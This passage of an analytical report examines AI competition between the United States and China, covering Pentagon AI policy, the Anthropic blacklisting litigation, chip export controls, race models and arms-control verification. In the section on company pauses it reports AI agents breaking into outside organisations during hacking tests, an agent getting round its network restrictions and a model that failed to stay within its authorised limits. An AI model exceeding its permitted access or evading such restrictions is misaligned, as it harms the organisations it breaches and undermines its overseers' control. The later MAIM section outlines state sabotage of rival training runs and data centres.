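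- The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same weapon for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.

Some of this removes waste. If the Army has already established that a jamming device is safe, the Navy learns little by repeating the review. According to the department's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum also leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise anyone to compromise public safety. Delay also puts people at risk when drones threaten a base. The danger is that officials must justify a refusal in writing but have less to explain when they approve, so they will tend to approve doubtful cases.

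The Pentagon's rules for software, by contrast, have added safety checks. On 8 September it began requiring AI-written code to go through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by people, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A human must approve any AI-generated change to a safety- or security-critical function. Development teams remain fully accountable for the code and must record which models they used. The document containing these rules also promotes faster delivery, so at least one part of the department has tried to pursue both safety and speed.

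The pressure for speed hasn't eased since. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and exactly two months later officials issued an internal memo with near-term deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2 December 2026).

### Two million users

GenAI.mil is the part of the strategy that most military employees have encountered. The Pentagon launched the platform in December 2025 to give staff access to commercial AI models, first Google's Gemini and later OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Use grew extremely fast, but officials have counted it differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave two of the best-known figures in a talk covered by DefenseScoop in *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*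 (Graham, 2026) gives the latest figure.

| Date | Number | What officials said they were counting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | "AI users" in the department | DefenseScoop |
| About February 2026 | Over 1 million | Unique users since the launch | MeriTalk |
| 12 June 2026 | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| Late June 2026 | Over 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used" the platform in its first six months | Department of War |
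| September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

The two June figures are hard to reconcile, because if 1.5 million people used AI every day and about 1.6 million had ever tried the platform, more than nine in ten of those who tried it used it daily. Michael probably gave the number of people who had used it at least once. The September figure is more impressive, because it covers a single week and equals about two-thirds of the 3 million people to whom the Pentagon was offering the tools (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*).

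Rapid adoption isn't in itself evidence of carelessness. The platform is meant to reduce office drudgery, and Michael's examples included job descriptions and a report to Congress that staff could draft in 5 hours instead of 200. But he also said that before the Pentagon launched it, "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that", though he added that written policies and guardrails now exist. About 50,000 people, roughly one for every 30 users by his count, had signed up for training, and there was a waiting list, so most users were learning on the job.

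Staff had also built more than 100,000 agents for particular tasks. Michael compared the risks to those of a web browser, which employees can also misuse. The comparison is fair for a chatbot that answers questions, but an agent can act on its own mistakes before anyone sees them. Michael was talking about ordinary employees. He expected combat uses to grow as "we get more familiar and have the right policies in place", so he seemed to want the policies first there.

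### The dispute with Anthropic

The American company Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract that July. Talks over putting Claude on GenAI.mil broke down in September 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon had insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in its court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

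Hegseth's January strategy made the Pentagon's demand a general rule by giving officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In late February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to unrestricted use. He accepted that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. He objected to fully autonomous weapons partly on safety grounds, because he thinks today's frontier models aren't reliable enough for them. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects civil liberties and would matter even if the technology worked perfectly.

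In response, President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. On 4 March Hegseth sent two notices, under different laws, declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged one notice in a federal court in San Francisco. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reports that the company took the other to the federal appeals court in Washington on 9 March.

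The two courts reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and struck them down on 27 August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) quotes her remark that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliation. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which made a real fear of sabotage seem unlikely. Her order doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy anything, and *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that it may still choose another supplier.

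The appeals court in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from performing national-security tasks. The law, as he read it, depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the majority did not doubt the company's noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions",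 as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. In practice, Anthropic is barred from Pentagon work but can sell to the rest of the government. On 13 October it asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the court had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant it because the court had since 2018 reversed three major rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

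The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what Anthropic refused. On the day that Morse's article appeared, Emil Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk, because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans would be much wider than the two in Anthropic's petition, and Michael may have been thinking of an earlier version of the terms. The Pentagon had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to the same CNBC reporting, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces. The limits evidently allowed a good deal of military work.

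The Pentagon has a serious argument about control. No commander wants to discover during an operation that a contractor's software won't do something legal, and voters can remove a government but not a company's management. A state with no rivals might make the same demand, so the dispute is weaker evidence than Hegseth's strategy that the government is trading safety for speed. But the government did penalise a supplier for a limit that the supplier defended on grounds of reliability, and other suppliers will have noticed.

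They will also have noticed that Anthropic survived. The company puts its losses at billions of dollars, though no court has confirmed this. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that its shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, the largest ever. A firm with large civilian sales can afford to turn down the Pentagon, but a small company that sells mainly to the military probably can't.

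### What outsiders can see of China's military

Chinese doctrine gives AI a central place too. The country's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, a term Chinese officers use for combat in which AI helps with everything from logistics to command. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 report by researchers at Georgetown University, examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts from 2020 and found that the armed forces were buying AI for uses including autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, maintenance and target recognition.

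These contract records are a poor guide to safety. They show what a unit ordered but rarely whether the system worked, how long engineers tested it, or whether anyone shortened the tests because of competition with the United States. The most sensitive purchases are secret, so public records may overrepresent routine ones. The 2020 contracts also predate today's general-purpose models, so they cannot show whether Chinese officers are rushing those models into service.

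The United States looks more reckless than China in the available documents, partly because more of its documents are public. Hegseth's strategy is public, reporters obtained the targeting doctrine, and a company took the Pentagon to court and won one of its two cases. A Chinese firm would find it much harder to bring or win such a case. The Communist Party's insistence on firm control over the army may make Chinese commanders wary of handing decisions to machines, but a campaign from the top to modernise may also push them to report success before the systems are ready. Outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger without test results or honest accounts of failures, and the lack of a Chinese statement as blunt as Hegseth's is not evidence of caution.

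American planners face the same information gap. If they can't see how carefully China tests its AI systems, they may assume it is moving fast and speed up to match, as they did with Soviet bombers and missiles.

### Civilian policy and the companies' own brakes

Officials also cite the rivalry to argue against restraint outside the armed forces. When leading AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reported. Michael, in his June talk, worried about Americans who oppose new data centres and said that China would put one "wherever they want". Neither remark changed a safety rule. The Pentagon officer objected only to slowing down alone, and a pause that China joined would meet that objection. Michael was complaining about electricity and local consent, which have little to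 do with how well anyone tests a model.

A clearer example of a weakened civilian procedure has no visible connection to China. The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI policy so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement in it, including the list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and can't waive legal requirements. The department kept its ban on relying solely on AI for arrests, searches or refusals of benefits. In the new policy, the department describes the change as a way to advance innovation while managing risk. The change shows that not every rule relaxed since 2025 is the result of an arms race, because governments also loosen rules for other reasons, such as impatience with paperwork.

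In February 2026 Anthropic, which had kept its limits on military use, rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Making a safety commitment conditional on rivals is close to what the race models predict. But Anthropic changed a promise about the future, which is different from releasing a system that the old promise would have held back.

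Both leading companies slowed down later that year. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, stopped its external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got round its network restrictions. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters.

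These pauses are evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety. Each delayed the company while its rivals could keep working, and no government ordered them. But most followed incidents, after which a company that carried on as before would have risked lawsuits, regulation and another accident. They were also partial or short. The shelved release is stronger evidence, since internal tests led OpenAI to give up a product launch before the model had reached the public. OpenAI held the model back even though military buyers had told suppliers that they wanted new models within 30 days of release.

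The pauses are weaker evidence of how governments would act, because a general may fear that withdrawing a model will lose a battle, while a company that withdraws one loses sales. The companies' customers and investors also learned about the July incidents within weeks, but they might never have found out if the agents had been running on a classified network.

### Looking for harm

The Iran war is the most obvious place to look for deaths that AI or haste might have caused. American forces reportedly used AI extensively in the campaign. One strike hit a primary school beside a naval base in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. A faulty database, a hurried analyst or bad software could each lead to a strike on a school next to a military target, so the strike alone does not show whether AI was involved.

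Michael said in June that specialists still drew up target lists "independent of AI", and that software then helped them decide when to strike, based on the weather and the position of friendly forces. If that is accurate, AI didn't choose the school. But Michael is in charge of promoting the technology, and he was speaking generally, not reporting a finding about Minab. The case would resemble the rushed reactor repairs at Mayak only if investigators showed that an AI system had contributed, that ordinary testing would have caught the fault, and that somebody had cut the testing to save time.

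Smaller harms could easily go unnoticed. Models sometimes invent facts, and an invented figure in a staff report may pass through several offices before it affects a decision, yet no one would record it as an accident. A Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers would help outsiders find patterns that no single unit can see, provided that the reports don't all remain classified.

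The lack of a documented accident in the first year of the strategy is weak evidence that the faster pace has been safe. The Pentagon gave its AI projects six months to produce a first demonstration, so some of the systems that Hegseth wanted to speed up had barely reached their users by the end of 2026. Governments have also hidden dangerous releases for years, as the United States did with the Green Run and the Soviet Union did with the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

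## Do larger chip stocks and export controls make restraint easier or harder?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. Some supporters defend the policy as a safety measure, arguing that a large lead would let the United States slow down and leave China with little to gain from taking risks. Critics expect the policy to make China more determined to catch up and less willing to discuss limits. Both effects can happen at once, so whether the controls make restraint easier depends largely on which effect is larger.

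### Spending a lead on safety

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is among the best-known advocates of democracies keeping a lead in AI. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own chip supply, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. His main concerns were power and what an authoritarian government might do with very capable AI. He made the safety argument more directly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He argued that denying chips to authoritarian states for a few years would give democracies extra time, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully.

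Armstrong's race model supports Amodei, since the leader takes more care as its lead grows. But chip controls don't oblige a real leader to spend the extra time on safety. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy, for example, demands the same speed whatever the lead. American companies also race one another, and keeping chips out of China doesn't widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei answers that democracies can restrain their own companies by law, and that this should be easier than reaching a deal with Beijing. If he is right, a lead over China removes one excuse for not passing such a law, but it would be the law that slowed the companies down.

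The lead also has to last. The United States hosts about seven times as much AI compute as China. If China's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently has, it would reach today's American level in about two years. A lead in finished models is probably shorter, because better algorithms let a follower match an older model with fewer chips, and a thief can simply copy a model.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from the policy he recommends. His best-known opponent, Jensen Huang, also had a commercial interest, as he ran Nvidia until November 2026. Huang argued for years that shutting American chipmakers out of China would only help their Chinese competitors.

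### What a rival does when it can't buy

A state that can't rely on foreign chips has a strong reason to make its own. If it succeeds, its former suppliers lose their leverage over it, and its chip stock becomes much harder for outsiders to estimate, because analysts rely largely on sales by a few big designers. Huawei already ships memory of its own design without disclosing who makes it, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

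Export controls can also make Chinese officials distrust safety proposals. A limit on large training runs would favor the country that is ahead, and Chinese officials have grounds for suspecting American motives. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs of American rules from December 2024, describes the rules' aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. Officials who know of that aim may see a proposed joint pause as another way to pursue it.

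Buyers who expect a ban also hurry to order before it takes effect, as Chinese companies did with H20s and memory. Each new threat of controls can therefore add to the stockpile the controls were meant to prevent.

Armstrong's formula, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, shows how these effects could cancel out. If controls increase a country's lead from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity stays at 0.5, its safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the controls also raise enmity to 0.9, its safety falls to 0.33, below the original 0.4. Nobody can measure either quantity for real countries, so the record of the past four years is a better guide.

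### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) finds a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, which BIS has followed "in fits and starts". The main steps were these:

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them.
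- 17 October 2023: BIS reinforces those controls, according to BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, and adds more products and countries.
- 2 December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that it also covers the parameters of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained on 10^26 operations or more. In May the Trump administration announces that it won't enforce the rule.
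- April 2025: Washington stops sales of the H20, and allows them again that summer.
- December 2025: President Trump says that Nvidia may sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers.
- 13 January 2026: BIS formally replaces its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review.
- 31 May 2026: BIS reminds exporters that they also need licences to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as Quartz (2026) reported.
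- 16 November 2026: BIS releases a rule on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

The January 2026 rule was meant to allow chip sales to China while preserving the American lead. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Each chip had to pass through the United States for independent testing, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff on it. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers and, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), prevent barred users, including those tied to foreign militaries, from using the chips remotely. None of these conditions concerned how safely anyone used the chips to develop AI.

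Nvidia shipped few H200s to China at first. In late February it had a licence to export small amounts but had earned no revenue from them, and it didn't know whether Beijing would let any in, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. In testimony to Congress on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, still described shipments as "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

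By then the main obstacle was China's state planning agency, which had to approve each purchase separately. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* compares this to Washington's method, with a cap on quantities and a rule about where the chips may go. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of the H200 and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them to China, and gave no reason.

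This sequence supports the critics, because China remained unwilling to depend on American chips after Washington lifted its ban. After the H20 ban, Chinese officials took emergency measures to move companies to domestic chips, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Eric Xu, a Huawei leader quoted in the report, accepts that Chinese chips are slower than imported ones but values their guaranteed supply. However, China had pursued self-sufficiency in chips for years before 2022, so the controls probably accelerated the policy rather than created it.

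### What the controls did to Chinese chipmaking

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments there fell by 44 per cent to 678,000. Baptista and Pan report these figures from the research firm IDC in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. IDC put Nvidia's market share at 34 per cent, although Huang had told investors that it had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. He may have meant only the advanced chips that Nvidia had official permission to sell. IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones.

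Forecasts for the whole year differ even more. IDC expects shipments of AI chips in China to grow by 19 per cent. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) cites TrendForce, which expects China's shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by 83 per cent, to 5 million. The two firms probably count different chips. Their disagreement fits the critics' warning that a domestic industry is harder for outsiders to track than a few large foreign suppliers.

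Counting units also makes Chinese makers look stronger than they are, because many of their chips are slower and suit only certain tasks. Supporters of controls can point to continuing shortages of chips as well as memory. According to a leaked transcript, the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best developers, told investors in May 2026 that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000, or 8 per cent. He reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the transcript.

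The export controls have given the United States some time, but China has used the same time to build a chip industry that will make later controls less effective. Anyone who defends the controls on safety grounds needs to show what the United States did with that time, and the Pentagon's strategy suggests that the country did not devote most of it to caution.

### Closing the rental route

The November 2026 rule covers the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which forecasters expected to be the fastest-growing part of China's compute. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear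 that buyers there will pass them on.

"Large amounts" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is about 750 H100s. TechCrunch calculated the same figure, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeated it. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips.

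At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take more than 50 years to do the computation estimated for Grok 4. The rule therefore covers companies that only run a chatbot abroad, as well as those training a frontier model. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban.

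Unlike most earlier controls, BIS's remote-access rule can apply to chips that are already in place. If a foreign data centre starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. BIS also removed the controls on model parameters that came with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American policy now relies more heavily on controlling chips, although a finished model is easier to move than chips are.

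The rule has mixed effects on joint restraint. When Chinese companies rent chips abroad, the United States has some leverage, because a foreign data centre that depends on American suppliers can cut them off. BIS will also learn more about who uses the chips when it grants licences, since data centres have to check who owns their customers. But refusing licences gives Chinese companies more reason to switch to domestic chips, which the United States cannot shut off or easily count.

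### What happened to the talks

Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Two days later, the day the rule took effect, Xi Jinping received Trump in Shenzhen. NDTV reported that, according to the Chinese account, both sides pledged closer cooperation on AI. The two governments had also held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, between two rounds of tighter export controls.

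These meetings are evidence against the critics' strongest claim, that export controls end talks. The controls may even give China a reason to keep talking. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the same news service that Beijing needs to stop a spiral of further controls. But a government that talks to get controls lifted may have no interest in limiting its own AI, and a general pledge to cooperate commits it to very little.

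It is also unclear whether Washington was using the rule to get concessions. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the rule was a response to the scandal over Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia a week earlier amid allegations involving a Chinese spy. China rejects the allegations. If Doshi is right, the timing reflected American politics, and a Chinese official who took it as a clue to American strategy would have been mistaken.

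### When cheaper chips make a race safer

Controls make computing dearer for one side, and subsidies make it cheaper for whoever receives them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out how such price changes might affect safety. Each player in their model buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. Better performance can also make a system harder to keep safe. In symbols,

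performance p = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety s = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the player is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly results improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The variable s is the odds that the player avoids a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance.

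Suppose chips become cheaper and a player doubles its compute for both purposes. Its safety, s, changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 0.5, s rises from 4 to about 4.8, and the probability of avoiding a disaster rises from 80 to 83 per cent. If θ is 2, s falls to 2.8 and the probability falls to 74 per cent. For identical players, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes the race safer when θ is below α/β and more dangerous when θ is above it. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models.

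The effect of subsidising only one player depends on the size of the subsidy. A very large one brings the probability of a safe outcome close to 100 per cent, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured player can use its cheap compute for safety. A small one can lower that probability by making the player stronger without taking its rivals out of the race. This supports Amodei's argument only if the lead is overwhelming. The result also assumes that players want performance only to win. A country that wants better AI for its army or economy would keep pursuing performance even without a rival.

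Helping the player who is more afraid of a disaster can backfire. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tested, the less worried rival responded to such a subsidy by cutting corners on safety, and the careful player couldn't make up the difference. This weakens the case for strengthening one side because it seems more responsible.

The supplier in the model can't control how customers use its chips, so compute it sells cheaply to promote safety may be used to improve performance instead. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer a discount for committing to a certain level of safety. A government could similarly give safety researchers free time on a public supercomputer, though a company might then move its own chips from safety to other work. The findings are patterns that appeared when the model was solved by computer for many sets of numbers, not mathematical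 proofs.

### How a reserve shortens a breakout

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and China decided to cheat. The 600,000 H200s that were sitting in Hong Kong in early November could in theory do that much computation in five days. Installing them would take far longer, probably most of the three to six months that newly bought chips need before they can be used. The stockpile would save China only the time it takes to manufacture and deliver chips, but under export controls new chips might never arrive.

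The chips would also need power. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, so 600,000 chips would need about 750 megawatts. Hong Kong's 47 data centres have about 581 megawatts in total, and they already have customers. The chips would be much more useful on the mainland, where China is building data centres faster than it can fill them with good chips. How quickly a state could break out therefore depends as much on its empty, powered data centres as on its chip stockpile.

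Chips already in use would let a state abandon an agreement even faster than stockpiled ones. A company that runs a chatbot on a large cluster could switch the cluster to training without installing anything. China has more to fear from this than the United States does, because far more of the working chips are in the United States. China would therefore be unlikely to give up its reserves under an agreement that did not also restrict American data centres.

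Large stocks can make some agreements easier, because hidden chips matter less. If each side openly ran 5 million H100e, a secret reserve of 100,000 would add 2 per cent to one side's total. If a treaty cut both sides to 200,000, the same reserve would add 50 per cent. Rivals who don't trust each other might therefore accept a limit on further growth long before they accept deep cuts.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

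A large lead could also provoke the country that is behind into drastic action. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. A state close to developing superintelligence may be able to dominate every other state if it keeps control of the system, and puts everybody in danger if it doesn't. Its rivals lose either way, so they have good reason to stop the project first. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. It argues that the United States and China are already in this standoff, because each could wreck the other's project and neither could fully protect its own.

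They propose an escalation ladder. A state begins by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it sees a dangerous one, it sabotages the work covertly, for example by having hackers or insiders introduce faults into a training run. It can then move to open cyberattacks on the data centre or the power stations that supply it, and after that to missiles. As a last resort, it threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI. To keep the standoff stable, the two sides should explain their ladders to each other in advance, build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, and eventually accept some inspection. In theory, a state that expects sabotage won't start a dash for superintelligence.

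Critics have asked what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI that improves itself with little human involvement, faster than people can follow. But developers hand over research to AI gradually, so a project may not cross the line on any particular day. A state would be attacking a normal business if it acted too early, and might be too late if it waited for proof. Later that year, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence doesn't need perfectly sharp limits and that states can make their limits clearer by talking. That is reasonable for a slow build-up, but it helps less if the most important progress takes a few weeks inside one company.

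Another objection is that a state could spread its chips over many sites or hide them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that a project big enough to matter is hard to conceal, and that burying a giant data centre would be very expensive and take three to five times as long as building a normal one. Even then, spies could recruit its staff and hackers could attack its software. This is a good answer for buildings, but it is weaker for the models themselves, because a developer can keep copies of a model's parameters in several places and resume training elsewhere after an attack. A chip reserve would speed up that recovery, so stockpiling weakens this kind of deterrence as well as shortening a breakout. Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a discouraging precedent, since Iraq responded with a larger and more secret nuclear programme.

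The threat of sabotage could also start a war. In 2025, Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, were among those who questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM threatens to attack first, over something its rival is building at home. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that the ladder gives leaders non-violent options before missiles, and that letting a rival race to superintelligence unopposed would be more dangerous. But large training runs often fail without any sabotage, and engineers who know that a rival may be covertly tampering with them could mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

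Physical attacks on data centres, among the more violent steps on the ladder, have already happened. During the Iran war in March 2026, Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks interrupted cloud services in the region and showed that data centres are now military targets and that inexpensive weapons can put one out of action. They are poor evidence for MAIM, though, because the sites ran ordinary cloud services and a war had already begun. Amazon advised customers in the region to move their work to data centres elsewhere, and a developer with enough spare chips could move a training run in the same way.

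## Why have some arms limits held and others failed?

A treaty would be a less dangerous way than sabotage to restrain a rival's AI, but rivals have rarely agreed to limit weapons of any kind. This is puzzling because two countries that build up together can spend heavily without either gaining on the other. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this incomplete, since a state could prove its honesty by letting foreign inspectors look wherever they liked. They try to explain why states seldom allow such inspections.

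### When no inspection satisfies both sides

Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons can also learn how well its troops could defend it, what equipment they lack and where to aim a missile. For an agreement to hold, inspectors must therefore learn enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather attack or build weapons than keep the agreement.

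Suppose that state B promises not to build a weapon and state A inspects. B would gain 6 points by building it undetected and lose 4 if A caught it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of catching it, because B's expected gain (0.4 × 6) then equals its expected loss (0.6 × 4). The agreement is worth 4 points to A, so A will keep it unless it could gain more than 4 by using what its inspectors learn against B.

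| | Chance of catching B (at least 60% needed) | A's gain from turning on B (no more than 4 allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Light inspection | 30% | 2 |
| Intrusive inspection | 80% | 7 |

States A and B would both be better off with an arms limit they could rely on, but they reach no agreement because light inspection misses too much cheating and intrusive inspection reveals too much. A compromise doesn't help if the chance of catching B and A's possible gain from what it learns rise together at a steady rate. Inspections with a 60 per cent chance of catching B would give A a possible gain of 5, while inspections that kept that gain to 4 would catch B only half the time.

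The points are invented, and Coe and Vaynman's model runs over many rounds, but it depends on the same two thresholds. The model also suggests ways to make a treaty work. Satellites could raise the chance of detection without visits. Negotiators could design inspections that reveal less about anything besides B's compliance. Or the treaty could let B keep a hundred weapons instead of none, so that a few secret extra ones would matter less. If that cut B's gain from cheating to 2 points, a one-in-three chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

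Iraq shows how badly a conflict between the two conditions can end. It obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, and American officials concluded that it was hiding something, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq couldn't open the most suspicious buildings to inspectors without helping the plotters.

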